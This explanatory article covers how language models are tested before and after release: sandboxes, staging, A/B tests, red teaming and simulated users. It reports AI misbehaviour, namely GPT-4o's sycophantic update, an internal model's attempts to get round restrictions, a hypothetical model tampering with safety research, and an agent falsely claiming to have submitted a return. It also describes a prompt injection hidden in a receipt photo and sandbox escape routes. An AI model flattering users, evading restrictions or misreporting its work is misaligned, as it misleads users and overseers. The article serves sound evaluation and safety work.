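# Testing language models in sandboxes, before release and in use: what it shows and what it misses

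## What are a sandbox, a staging environment and production for a language model?

A large language model is a program that takes text as input and produces more text, based on what it learned from a very large number of examples. Companies build these models into chatbots, programming tools and customer service agents. A developer tests each new version in a series of environments, starting on isolated computers where the model's actions have no outside effect and ending in the live service that customers use. Testing continues after release because real users make requests that the testers did not anticipate. The terms "sandbox", "staging" and "production" come from ordinary software engineering. They fit language models imperfectly, because the same model can behave quite differently depending on what a company connects it to.

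Suppose a shop wants a chat assistant to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, the assistant looks up the order, checks it against the shop's refund rules, and then refunds the money, refuses, or hands the customer over to an employee. The shop pays an AI company for access to a model instead of training its own, and builds the rest of the system itself. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to show how AI reaches users: a customer service chatbot running on another company's model.

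### The model and the system around it

Bengio and colleagues distinguish the model from the system. GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The shop's deployed system includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation ("refund up to £100 without asking a manager"). It also includes tools, which are functions the model can call, such as an order lookup and a payment function, and perhaps a memory of earlier chats with the same customer. Safeguards (filters, classifiers and monitors) block or flag harmful use. Serving software runs the model, feeds it the conversation and carries out its tool calls.

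Much testing happens at the point where the model calls a tool. To issue a refund, for example, the model writes a short piece of structured text that names the payment function, the order number and the amount. The serving software recognises this text as a tool call, runs the function and adds the result to the conversation, and the model continues from there. Because the software makes the payment, a tester can protect the shop's money by replacing the payment function and leaving the model unchanged. But if the software fails to recognise the call, a working model will look broken. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) reports such a problem at the digital bank Nubank, where tests before release exposed a serving configuration that lacked the component for reading tool calls.

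Nubank's tests also illustrate how much a system can vary while the model stays fixed. The bank built five versions of an agent that helps customers with their cards, all on OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and changed only the prompt, the rules for using tools and the surrounding architecture. In simulated conversations, the rate at which the agent needlessly passed the customer to a human ranged from 16.0% in the best version to 34.0% in the two worst. Both of the worst were manual revisions of earlier versions that had done better. A second language model did the scoring, so the exact rates are uncertain, but scoring errors probably don't explain a twofold difference.

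Some failures have nothing to do with the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a video-processing application that Microsoft's testers attacked. The application used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video library, which let a specially made video file reach the service's internal resources. Putting questions to the model would not have revealed this flaw. Conversely, an attack that works on the bare model may fail against the finished product because an input filter stops it. Suppose the shop's model, tested alone, will agree to refund £900 to anyone who claims to be the manager. If the payment function refuses anything above £100, the damage is limited. Raising that cap later would increase the risk without changing the model's test result. A test result therefore applies only to the specific combination of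 model version, prompt, tools and safeguards that was tested.

### Three kinds of environment

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which a model can act without affecting real systems. Bengio and colleagues define it in terms of restrictions, such as cutting off internet access or limiting which files a system may touch. Besides containing the model, a sandbox has to imitate the real world. A sealed, empty computer would contain the refund assistant but couldn't be used to test refunds, because the assistant needs an order to look up, a customer to answer and a payment function that returns something.

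These jobs conflict, since every real connection that makes the imitation better is also a way out. Nubank compromised by intercepting the agent's tool calls and returning invented results in the right format. Tools that change something, such as one that reissues a card, were always faked, but sources that the agent only reads, such as a knowledge base, could stay live. Alcobaça and colleagues state that the tests therefore did not cover delays, side effects, lasting changes to records or the behaviour of the bank's own back-end systems.

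People are hard to imitate too. In 89.0% of Nubank's real conversations, the customer wrote 50 words or fewer in total, compared with only 22.4% of the simulated ones. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If containment fails, somebody outside the test may get hurt. Poor imitation hurts nobody during the test, but it can lead the shop to release an assistant that it would otherwise have held back.

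A staging environment, or pre-production environment, is a copy of all or part of the live service, in which engineers try a change before it reaches users. It is meant to match the live service, so the shop's staging copy would run the same website code, system prompt and serving software, but with made-up orders and a payment account that moves no money. In practice, staging environments and sandboxes overlap. Nubank's staging agent, for example, used the live definitions of its tools, but the tools that change state returned synthetic replies. Most of the engineering effort there went into keeping data formats, authentication and examples in line with the live service.

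Production is the live service, and production traffic is what passes through it. Studies of production traffic nearly always use only part of it. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. For most of their experiments they included only users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and they left out employees, business accounts, temporary chats and every conversation with a file attached. These exclusions are sensible for privacy and technical reasons, but a shop whose customers mostly send photographs of broken products would lose most of its refund cases if it excluded conversations with attachments.

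Deployment, incidentally, does not have to be public. Companies also deploy systems internally, for their own staff, and an internal system with access to real accounts can do real damage. (A "regulatory sandbox" is a different thing altogether: a legal arrangement under which an authority lets firms try out a product under supervision.)

### The usual sequence

One public account of the steps is in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which the company published after withdrawing an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users. OpenAI's staff run offline evaluations on fixed datasets, have internal experts talk with the new model, carry out safety evaluations (with red teaming for the most capable models), and then try the model on a small number of users before the full release. The company also planned an opt-in "alpha" phase for volunteers. Nubank went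 from offline evaluation to simulated customers, then to a live trial, then to its customers in Brazil. Put together, with testing after release added, the steps look like this:

| Stage | Where it runs | Who or what supplies the inputs | What can go wrong for real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline test sets | Sandbox, often without tools | A fixed file of prompts | Nothing directly; a good score may encourage a bad release |
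| Sandboxed agent tasks | Sandbox or staging | Set tasks, simulated users, invented tool replies | Nothing, as long as the sandbox holds |
| Internal use | Staging, or production for staff only | Employees | Staff rely on wrong answers; tools may touch company data |
| Trusted testers | Production, by invitation | Volunteers and outside experts | A few people who accepted the risk meet the failures |
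| A/B test | Production | A random share of ordinary users | People who never volunteered meet the failures |
| Full release | Production | Everyone, attackers included | Any failure can reach every user |
| Post-release testing | Production or a copy of it | Samples of real traffic, user reports, red teams | Harm may come before discovery; tests on the live service can disturb it |

For the refund assistant, the first stage might be a test on 400 customer messages with known right answers. For example, one customer wants a refund for a kettle bought twenty days ago, another for one bought forty days ago, and the shop's limit is thirty days. A program grades the replies, and staff can rerun all the messages overnight whenever someone edits the system prompt. The assistant can't move any money because it has no payment function yet.

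In the sandbox, the assistant talks to a second language model playing an irritated customer, an invented database holds the order, and a fake payment function always replies at once that the refund went through. This lets testers see mistakes that take several steps, such as refunding the wrong item from an order of three. But if the real payment system sometimes takes half a minute to answer, the assistant might try again before it gets a reply and issue the refund twice. The fake function can't expose this mistake because it answers instantly. A staging copy connected to a slow test version of the payment system might.

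Employees try the assistant next, but they aren't typical customers, because they know the refund rules and tend to write like people who know them. Fifty regular customers who volunteer will be more typical, though they are presumably more patient than someone with a broken kettle who is in a hurry. Then the shop sends, say, 2% of refund chats to the assistant at random, leaves the rest with the old process, and compares complaints, money paid out and cases closed without an employee. This is an A/B test because the chats are assigned at random, which also removes the bias that comes from using volunteers. It is also the first stage at which customers who haven't agreed to take part can lose money.

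A/B tests measure outcomes that simulation can only estimate. When Nubank compared its new card agent with the old one on live customers, the share of sessions that customers finished without asking for a human was 4.9 percentage points higher with the new agent. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, uses the term differently, to mean that hired annotators compare two models' answers side by side. This puts no live customers at risk, but it doesn't measure what customers go on to do.

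The source of the inputs can change how risky an application looks. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), ran a pilot that tested the same applications with fixed prompts, with red teaming and with what it calls field testing, in which people use an application in a realistic way. It scored each application for risk on a scale where 10 is worst. A travel planner scored 0.72 on the fixed prompts, 2.88 under red teaming and 2.36 in field testing, so the fixed prompts made it look safer than it was in realistic use. A meal planner looked riskier on the fixed prompts, scoring 6.30 there, 3.39 under red teaming and 2.80 in field testing. These scores are weak evidence because the travel planner had only five fixed prompts and the meal planner eight, but they make it hard to assume that a fixed test errs on the side of caution.

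### Red teaming, benchmarks and monitoring

Red teaming is a deliberate search for failures by people or programs acting as an adversary or a difficult user. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, trace the name to the US military of the 1960s, where a red team played the Soviet Union and a blue team played the United States. Computer security adopted the idea, and AI companies then borrowed it from computer security without agreeing on what it means. Feffer and colleagues compared six AI exercises and found that they differed in purpose, in who took part, in whether testing was repeated over several rounds and in how much the organisers published. In some, testers with little time kept returning to whichever kind of harmful output was easiest to produce. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from a company's statement that it has red-teamed a product unless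 they also know which version the testers had, which safeguards were switched on and how long the testers spent.

Microsoft's red team plays ordinary users as well as attackers. These users run into trouble by accident, and they include people in distress who turn to a chatbot. Bullwinkel and colleagues think a harmful reply is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it than when an attacker has worked to extract it, which seems right. They complain that most safety research looks only at the attacker.

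A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, scored the same way for every model. This makes it easy to repeat and good for comparing models, but it can measure only harms that somebody has already defined. A red teamer reads each reply and adapts the next message to it, so red teaming can find kinds of failure that no one had listed. However, it usually can't show how often a failure would occur. One successful attack shows that the failure is possible, but not whether it would happen in one conversation in ten or one in ten million. Benchmarks do produce percentages, but these are percentages of the chosen prompts, and Williams and colleagues point out that test designers often choose prompts because they are likely to cause trouble. A red team that finds no failures doesn't prove much either. Bengio and colleagues warn that testers often miss faults, particularly when they have little time or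 limited access to the system.

Monitoring means watching the live system as real people use it. Users flag bad replies, automatic classifiers raise alarms, and staff may read a random sample of responses at regular intervals. Ofcom calls these spot checks and ranks them among the simplest and least rigorous methods. Because the conversations are real, staff can use a random sample to estimate a failure's prevalence, which is how often it occurs in actual use. But monitoring finds a failure only after it has happened to a customer.

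At the shop, the benchmark is a file of 400 messages, and the assistant gets 97% of them right. A red teamer poses as head office, then hides an instruction in the photograph of a receipt, and gets a refund for a kettle she never bought. Two weeks after release, an employee reading a sample of real chats notices that the assistant has been rejecting valid claims from customers who misspell the product's name. The file contained no misspellings, and the red teamer had no reason to try one because she was trying to get money. The shop adds both cases to the file, so the next version of the assistant has to pass a test of 402 messages.

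## Why test in stages instead of once before release?

The most important test inputs come from people who don't have the product yet. The refund shop can write 400 test messages, but it won't think of everything an angry customer with a broken kettle might type. It can get those messages only by letting some customers use the assistant, and then a bad reply affects a real person. Each stage supplies kinds of input that the previous one couldn't, but mistakes do more harm. So it makes sense to learn as much as possible in the early stages, and to decide after each stage whether to go on.

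Suppose the assistant mishandles one refund in 500 and the shop handles 100,000 refund chats a month. Fifty volunteers with one chat each will probably not encounter the fault. A month's trial on 2% of chats will produce about four bad refunds, and a month of full release about 200. The trial could prevent most of those 200, but it will only delay the release unless somebody reads the results and has the authority to stop the release.

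OpenAI calls its general version of this argument "iterative deployment". Its *How we think about safety and alignment* describes AI progress as gradual, so that using each system teaches the company how to make the next one safe. It rejects the view that progress will come in one sudden jump, which developers could only practise for by treating today's systems with exaggerated caution. Iterative deployment works only as far as the lessons carry over, and OpenAI concedes that what it learned from earlier models is not definitive for later ones.

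OpenAI's early experience with GPT-3 supports the argument. It opened the model to developers in 2020, starting with a small private group. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), staff had prepared mainly for organised political disinformation, and had capped the length of generated text because earlier campaigns relied on long articles. They went on to stop hundreds of people who were misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. A pilot study later showed that the length caps had little effect on violations. This is OpenAI's account of its own work, but a company has little reason to invent wrong guesses.

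### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Testing in stages doesn't help much if the decisions between stages are bad. In April 2025 OpenAI put an update to GPT-4o through all its usual reviews, released it, and withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

The fault arose in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, several reward signals score them for qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened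 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its four usual reviews:

| Review | What it looked at | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, on fixed datasets | Generally good |
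| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model comes across in long hands-on use | Some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide and health | No reason to stop the launch |
| Small A/B test | User ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of the release tests tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but hadn't made that research part of the release process. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, add that OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, developed a sycophancy test in 2022.

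Accounts differ on how clearly the testers warned OpenAI. The company says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some worried more about tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a discussion channel about sycophancy. If they are right, the decision to launch looks worse than it does in OpenAI's account. Either way, managers gave good numbers more weight than the unease of experienced people.

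The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users complained straight away. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt as a quick partial fix. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first public statement, gave the number of weekly ChatGPT users as 500 million.

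OpenAI should have tested for sycophancy, as people usually conclude from this episode. The A/B test could not replace a sycophancy test because it counted thumbs-up ratings, and OpenAI had just trained the model to earn more of them. A longer trial with the same measures would probably have produced the same wrong result with greater statistical confidence. OpenAI admitted that it had concentrated on short-term feedback and neglected how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process.

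The other failure was in the decision rule. OpenAI knew before launch that testers were uneasy, but it gave the metrics more weight. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, attributes this to professional habit, since AI researchers make progress by raising scores and here had perhaps hundreds of measurable signals to weigh against a gut feeling. A sycophancy test will catch the same fault next time, but it won't help with a fault that testers sense before anyone can measure it. OpenAI therefore also promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and A/B results look good. It said it would give hands-on testing more weight and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

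OpenAI will find it harder to keep its promise to let judgement block a launch than its promise to add a new test. Lambert notes that models often seem odd and that it is hard to say what is wrong with them. If every tester's doubt stopped a launch, very little would ship. OpenAI doesn't say how many earlier updates turned out fine even though its testers disliked them, so outsiders can't tell how reliable the testers' instincts are. A sensible middle course would be to delay a launch by a few days when testers are uneasy and run a targeted test. In this case, asking the model about twenty bad business ideas would probably have been enough.

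### Releasing to a few people first

A limited release gives the developer time, and some control over who encounters the model's failures. The best-known early example is OpenAI's GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full version for fear of malicious use, as *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, 2019) explains. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November.

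Outside partners studied the models between these steps. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the largest 6.91. OpenAI said the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. A partner at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could train the model further to write propaganda for their cause. OpenAI still released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse in nine months. It had said in August that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the version then available, could change its plan.

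It is hard to tell whether staging GPT-2's release achieved anything. Solaiman and colleagues looked for misuse on public forums, but they acknowledge that they could not rule out misuse by states or sophisticated criminals. We would expect to find no misuse if the staging worked, but also if GPT-2 was never very dangerous. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, so the delay did not keep the technology out of circulation. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* also summarises a criticism that staged release postpones benefits along with harms, and makes it harder for independent researchers to evaluate a model they can't yet access.

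Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of a specific danger. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, contrasts this with GPT-2, which OpenAI restricted as a general precaution because it didn't know what the model could do. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They could use it only for defence.

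Each stage here was a larger group of users, whereas with GPT-2 it was a larger model. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 further organisations, each of which had to meet security requirements first. The early partners had by then found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. In October Anthropic opened three tiers of access that security professionals could apply for. It also staged the safeguards separately, planning to try new ones on a less dangerous Claude Opus model before relying on them for any model as capable as Mythos. In June it had written that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for general release of such capabilities.

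Vetted defenders can show what flaws a model is able to find and get a head start on repairing them, but they can't show how well its safeguards would hold up against criminals, because they don't behave like criminals. Some respondents to an expert survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), made a related objection, that bad actors can wait for the full release. With Mythos, those who wait will have fewer flaws to attack if partners repair them in the meantime, but Anthropic describes checking, reporting and fixing the flaws as the slow part.

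A developer can also release a model but restrict some of its abilities. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

### Internal use as a stage with its own risks

Anthropic's own staff used Mythos Preview before any outside partner did. The company was worried enough about the model's abilities to add a step it had never used before. For 24 hours, only a small group of testers had the first usable version, and it had no access to the internal tools that let a model act on company systems. The testers ran about a dozen assessments in parallel, including one that replayed a week of real coding requests from staff. They found no sign of coherent harmful goals and recommended going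 ahead. Wider internal use began on 24 February 2026.

In the safety report it published with the model, Anthropic says that this check missed the most concerning behaviours, which came to light only later, during monitored internal use. It gives several reasons. Its automated testing program could not easily simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours were so rare that testers needed a great many sessions to see one. Having only a single day also encouraged testers to look for blatant failures. Most importantly, keeping the group small made the test safer but exposed the model to less variety than ordinary work would. Every single test involves that trade-off, which is the main reason to follow it with another stage.

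OpenAI had a similar experience a few months later with a model built to work on its own for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use revealed unwanted behaviour that existing evaluations had missed, including attempts to get round restrictions. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and added a monitor that follows a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can add up to something nobody would approve. It then restored limited access. Both companies were reporting problems they had caught, so these cases don't show how many internal monitoring misses.

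Internal use can be risky even though the users are few and are employees, because they may connect the model to the company's real code, data and research. In a separate risk report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic considers a model that uses its access to tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research. A customer's refund assistant doesn't have the access to do this. Outsiders also see very little of internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that the public learns about it only when a company chooses to disclose it, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) finds no standard procedure for reporting it.

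Internal use is now the last stage for some models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (August 2026) reported that Anthropic's staff were using an unreleased model heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company did not plan to release it. Mills' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources, who said that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to reserve future models for internal use, and some people thought training should stop. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

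That reply seems right, because a model that never leaves the company may have access to its most sensitive systems, be used by only a narrow range of people, and never be examined by independent researchers. Companies may also have commercial reasons to keep models to themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had warned that competition could lead them to cut back on outside releases. Withholding a model protects the public from people who would misuse it, but it doesn't reduce the risks inside the company.

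### The objection that companies test on the public

Critics can fairly complain that staged release tests models on people who never agreed to take part. The April 2025 update reached every ChatGPT user within two days. The harm can be serious. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters connect these cases with a series of changes over several months that made the chatbot more sycophantic. One can't attribute them to the April update, which was live for only a few days.

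Developers reply that some failures appear only in use. The misuse of GPT-3 and the two cases of internal use are examples. The GPT-4o update is a poor one, because a test for sycophancy would have found the problem before release. OpenAI didn't run such a test, although a competitor already had one, and OpenAI's own testers had noticed something. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the reporters that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

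The reply is also weaker than it seems, because with both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's long-running model, the failures appeared while employees were using the model, before any customer had it. Those cases support a long period of monitored internal use. To justify exposing the public, a developer has to point to something only the public can supply, mainly a larger and more varied group of users. The GPT-4o case partly meets that standard. OpenAI said it had not seen people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice so much a year earlier, and a few hundred employees testing a model at work would be unlikely to reproduce those conversations. But small live trials have the same weakness to a lesser degree. Some of the experts in the 2024 survey thought that staged release could miss risks that arise only at large scale or among more diverse users, and one worried about false assurance.

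A company learns about a harm from public use only if it looks for that harm. In early 2025 OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but they weren't yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Users therefore bore the risk of a live test while the company missed the most important result. Testing on the public is easier to defend when the developer has already learned what it can from staff and volunteers, limits how many people are exposed, watches for the harms they might suffer, and can stop the test. The same conditions apply when a company changes a system already on the market.

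### Rolling back, and why published weights are different

A developer can stop a release only if it still controls the model. Companies usually host their models, running them on their own or rented servers and letting customers connect. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends starting with a small group of customers on a hosted service, because the developer can then easily update or withdraw every copy. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o took about a day, despite the size of the service.

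Even then, a rollback doesn't recover a refund that the shop has already paid or undo advice that somebody has followed. It also restores the older version's faults. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a release from late March, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had included among the versions that were too sycophantic. OpenAI didn't go back further because it wanted to keep that release's improvements in maths, science and coding. The shop should therefore test the version it would fall back on as well as the new one.

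A developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model, because anyone who has a copy can run it or train it further. When OpenAI released two such models in August 2025, its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledged that determined attackers could train away the models' refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access. OpenAI also published the weights at each stage of the GPT-2 release, so it could withhold the next size but could not take back the ones already released.

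A developer can still release a model in stages, offering a hosted version first and the weights later. This depends on keeping the weights secret in the meantime. Stability AI tried this in 2022 with Stable Diffusion, an image generator, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Before releasing its 2025 models, OpenAI trained the larger one for dangerous biological, chemical and cybersecurity tasks to see what an attacker could make it do. Its internal safety group concluded that the altered version stayed below the company's threshold for "High" capability. This test is more relevant than checking whether the original model refuses bad requests, since an attacker would start by removing the refusals. But it covers only the methods that OpenAI thought of and could carry out in 2025. If somebody later finds a better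 way to retrain the model, OpenAI can repeat the test, but it can't recall the copies it has already released.

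## How is a sandbox for an AI agent built, and what does each simplification cost?

A sandbox for an agent needs a barrier around it, a version of whatever the agent will work on, someone to make requests, and a way of judging what happened. Builders simplify all of these to save money or avoid danger, and each simplification hides some kind of failure. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) treats a sandbox as an experiment that includes a record of the risks it leaves open. It also proposes the useful rule that a claim about deployment is only as strong as the weakest piece of evidence it needs. By that rule, tests with the shop's instant fake payments can't support a claim that the assistant never refunds the same kettle twice.

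### The barrier

The isolation layer determines how much damage a bad command can do. Many sandboxes use a container, which gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host computer's kernel, the core of the operating system. A flaw in that kernel can let the program escape. A virtual machine usually takes more memory and starts more slowly, but it has its own kernel, so a program must break through another layer to escape. *SideKernel* (2026) also lists isolation inside a programming language's runtime, the software that executes the code. A container is probably enough for the refund assistant, which can only call functions that the shop has written, but a coding agent that can run any command needs stronger isolation.

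The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which offers containers for ordinary tests and virtual machines for high-risk ones. Its guidance covers separately which tools the model may use, how to stop it breaking into the host computer, and what it can reach over the network. The model runs outside the sandbox. When it issues a command, AISI's testing software, Inspect, sends the command into the sandbox and returns the result. This keeps the testing software out of the agent's direct reach, although AISI is considering the possibility that a future agent might attack Inspect from inside the sandbox.

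A strong container offers little protection if the agent has a password to something outside it. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) recommends giving each component a restricted view of the files, limited network access and no credentials unless somebody explicitly grants them. An engineer at the shop might copy the live server's settings, including the key to the real payment account, into the sandbox to save time. The network rules would allow connections to the payment company, because the tests use its practice service. A test that happened to contain a real order number could then pay out real money, even if the container worked perfectly.

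Strict resource limits can also make a capable agent fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes running the same Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, with six allowances of computing resources. Under the strictest, the system killed a container the moment it exceeded its allowance, and 5.8% of tasks failed through infrastructure errors. With no cap, 0.5% did, and the model's score was 6 percentage points higher. Up to about three times the recommended allowance, extra resources mainly prevented crashes and didn't significantly change the score. Beyond that, they let the agent solve tasks by methods that had previously run out of memory, such as installing large software libraries, so the score partly reflected the size of the container. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 percentage points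 unless the setups match.

### Invented orders and invented customers

The shop can build on the test data in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents that includes an invented online shop with 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 functions, seven of which change the database. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces the agent's written policy, which requires it to confirm who the customer is, describe any change it is about to make, and get an explicit yes.

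Yao and colleagues designed the database by hand, had GPT-4 write code to fill it, and then wrote 115 shop tasks, rewording each until it had only one correct outcome. They also simplified the rules. For example, a customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so a shop that allows several returns would have to change the code to test them.

Invented data can include awkward cases if somebody thinks of them. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes one from τ-bench's successor, in which a customer who paid for a tablet by gift card wants the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or to a gift card. The agent offered the Mastercard refund anyway, and a separate rule check blocked it. Real databases also contain problems that nobody thought of, such as a customer with two accounts or a refund that an employee left half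 finished.

Language models can play the customers cheaply. The seven that Jain and Sandhu (2026) compared in *UserProxyBench* cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation. But they make unusually easy customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks, then ran the same agent with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers. The simulators tended to give all the details at once and rarely got angry. As at Nubank, they also wrote longer messages than people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of the people's. The people were paid to role-play, and somebody who has really lost £40 on a kettle is probably harder to deal with, so the true gap may be larger.

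*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result on 18 of the shop tasks. On moderately difficult tasks, the agent succeeded 60% of the time with simulated customers but 39.0% with people in the United States. On the hardest tasks, it never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. This second difference is partly an artefact, because the researchers picked tasks that had failed in all five simulated runs, and some of those will have failed by bad luck. That doesn't explain the first difference. The agent also succeeded 50.6% of the time with White speakers of Standard American English but 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a shop testing only with simulated customers would have no reason to suspect.

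Changing the simulator can matter more than changing the assistant. Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout, and its average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulated customer had broken its own instructions, most often by volunteering information before the agent asked. This hardly affected the score, but it left the agent with less to find out for itself. A test can't show whether the refund assistant remembers to ask for the order number if the customer gives it at the start. More expensive simulators don't reliably follow their instructions better. The most expensive one followed all of them in 77.8% of conversations, compared with 84.5% for one that cost a tenth as much.

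Better prompting doesn't easily fix a simulator's faults either. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to correct the faults they had found, some of its habits became more human, but its overall score for resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

### Wiping the sandbox between tests

Most sandboxes start fresh for every task. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing agents' security, runs each task in a temporary container so that files left by one test can't affect the next. Otherwise, the shop's assistant might refuse a valid claim only because an earlier test had already refunded the same kettle.

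If every test starts with a clean database, a simulated customer can't come back the next day. Suppose the assistant promises on Monday that a refund will arrive within two days, and on Wednesday the customer asks where it is. An assistant that kept no record of its promise may start a second refund or deny that it promised one. To discover this, the shop has to save the database and the assistant's memory at the end of one conversation and load both into another. *AgentCanary* preserves the state in tasks that consist of several sessions, but somebody has to write those tasks.

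### Recording and scoring

An agent can claim to have done something that it hasn't. *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes a customer who wanted to return an electric kettle and a keyboard. The agent, running on the model Kimi K2.6, repeatedly confirmed that it had submitted the return, but the log contained only account and order lookups. A grader who read only the conversation would have marked it as a success, so a sandbox should record every tool call and check the database afterwards.

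A simulated customer is a poor grader for the same reason. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes one that expressed about equal satisfaction with two agents working on a YouTube channel, although one had delivered image files and the other only the prompts for making them.

τ-bench compares the final database with the one correct outcome, and checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. This is quick and objective, but it can pass an agent that returned an item without asking for confirmation, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. It also disagrees with people surprisingly often. The people in the study by Zhou and colleagues thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the automatic check failed, and considered 33% of those that it passed to be failures or only partial successes. The people aren't necessarily right. A customer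 whose refund went to the wrong card may leave the chat perfectly happy.

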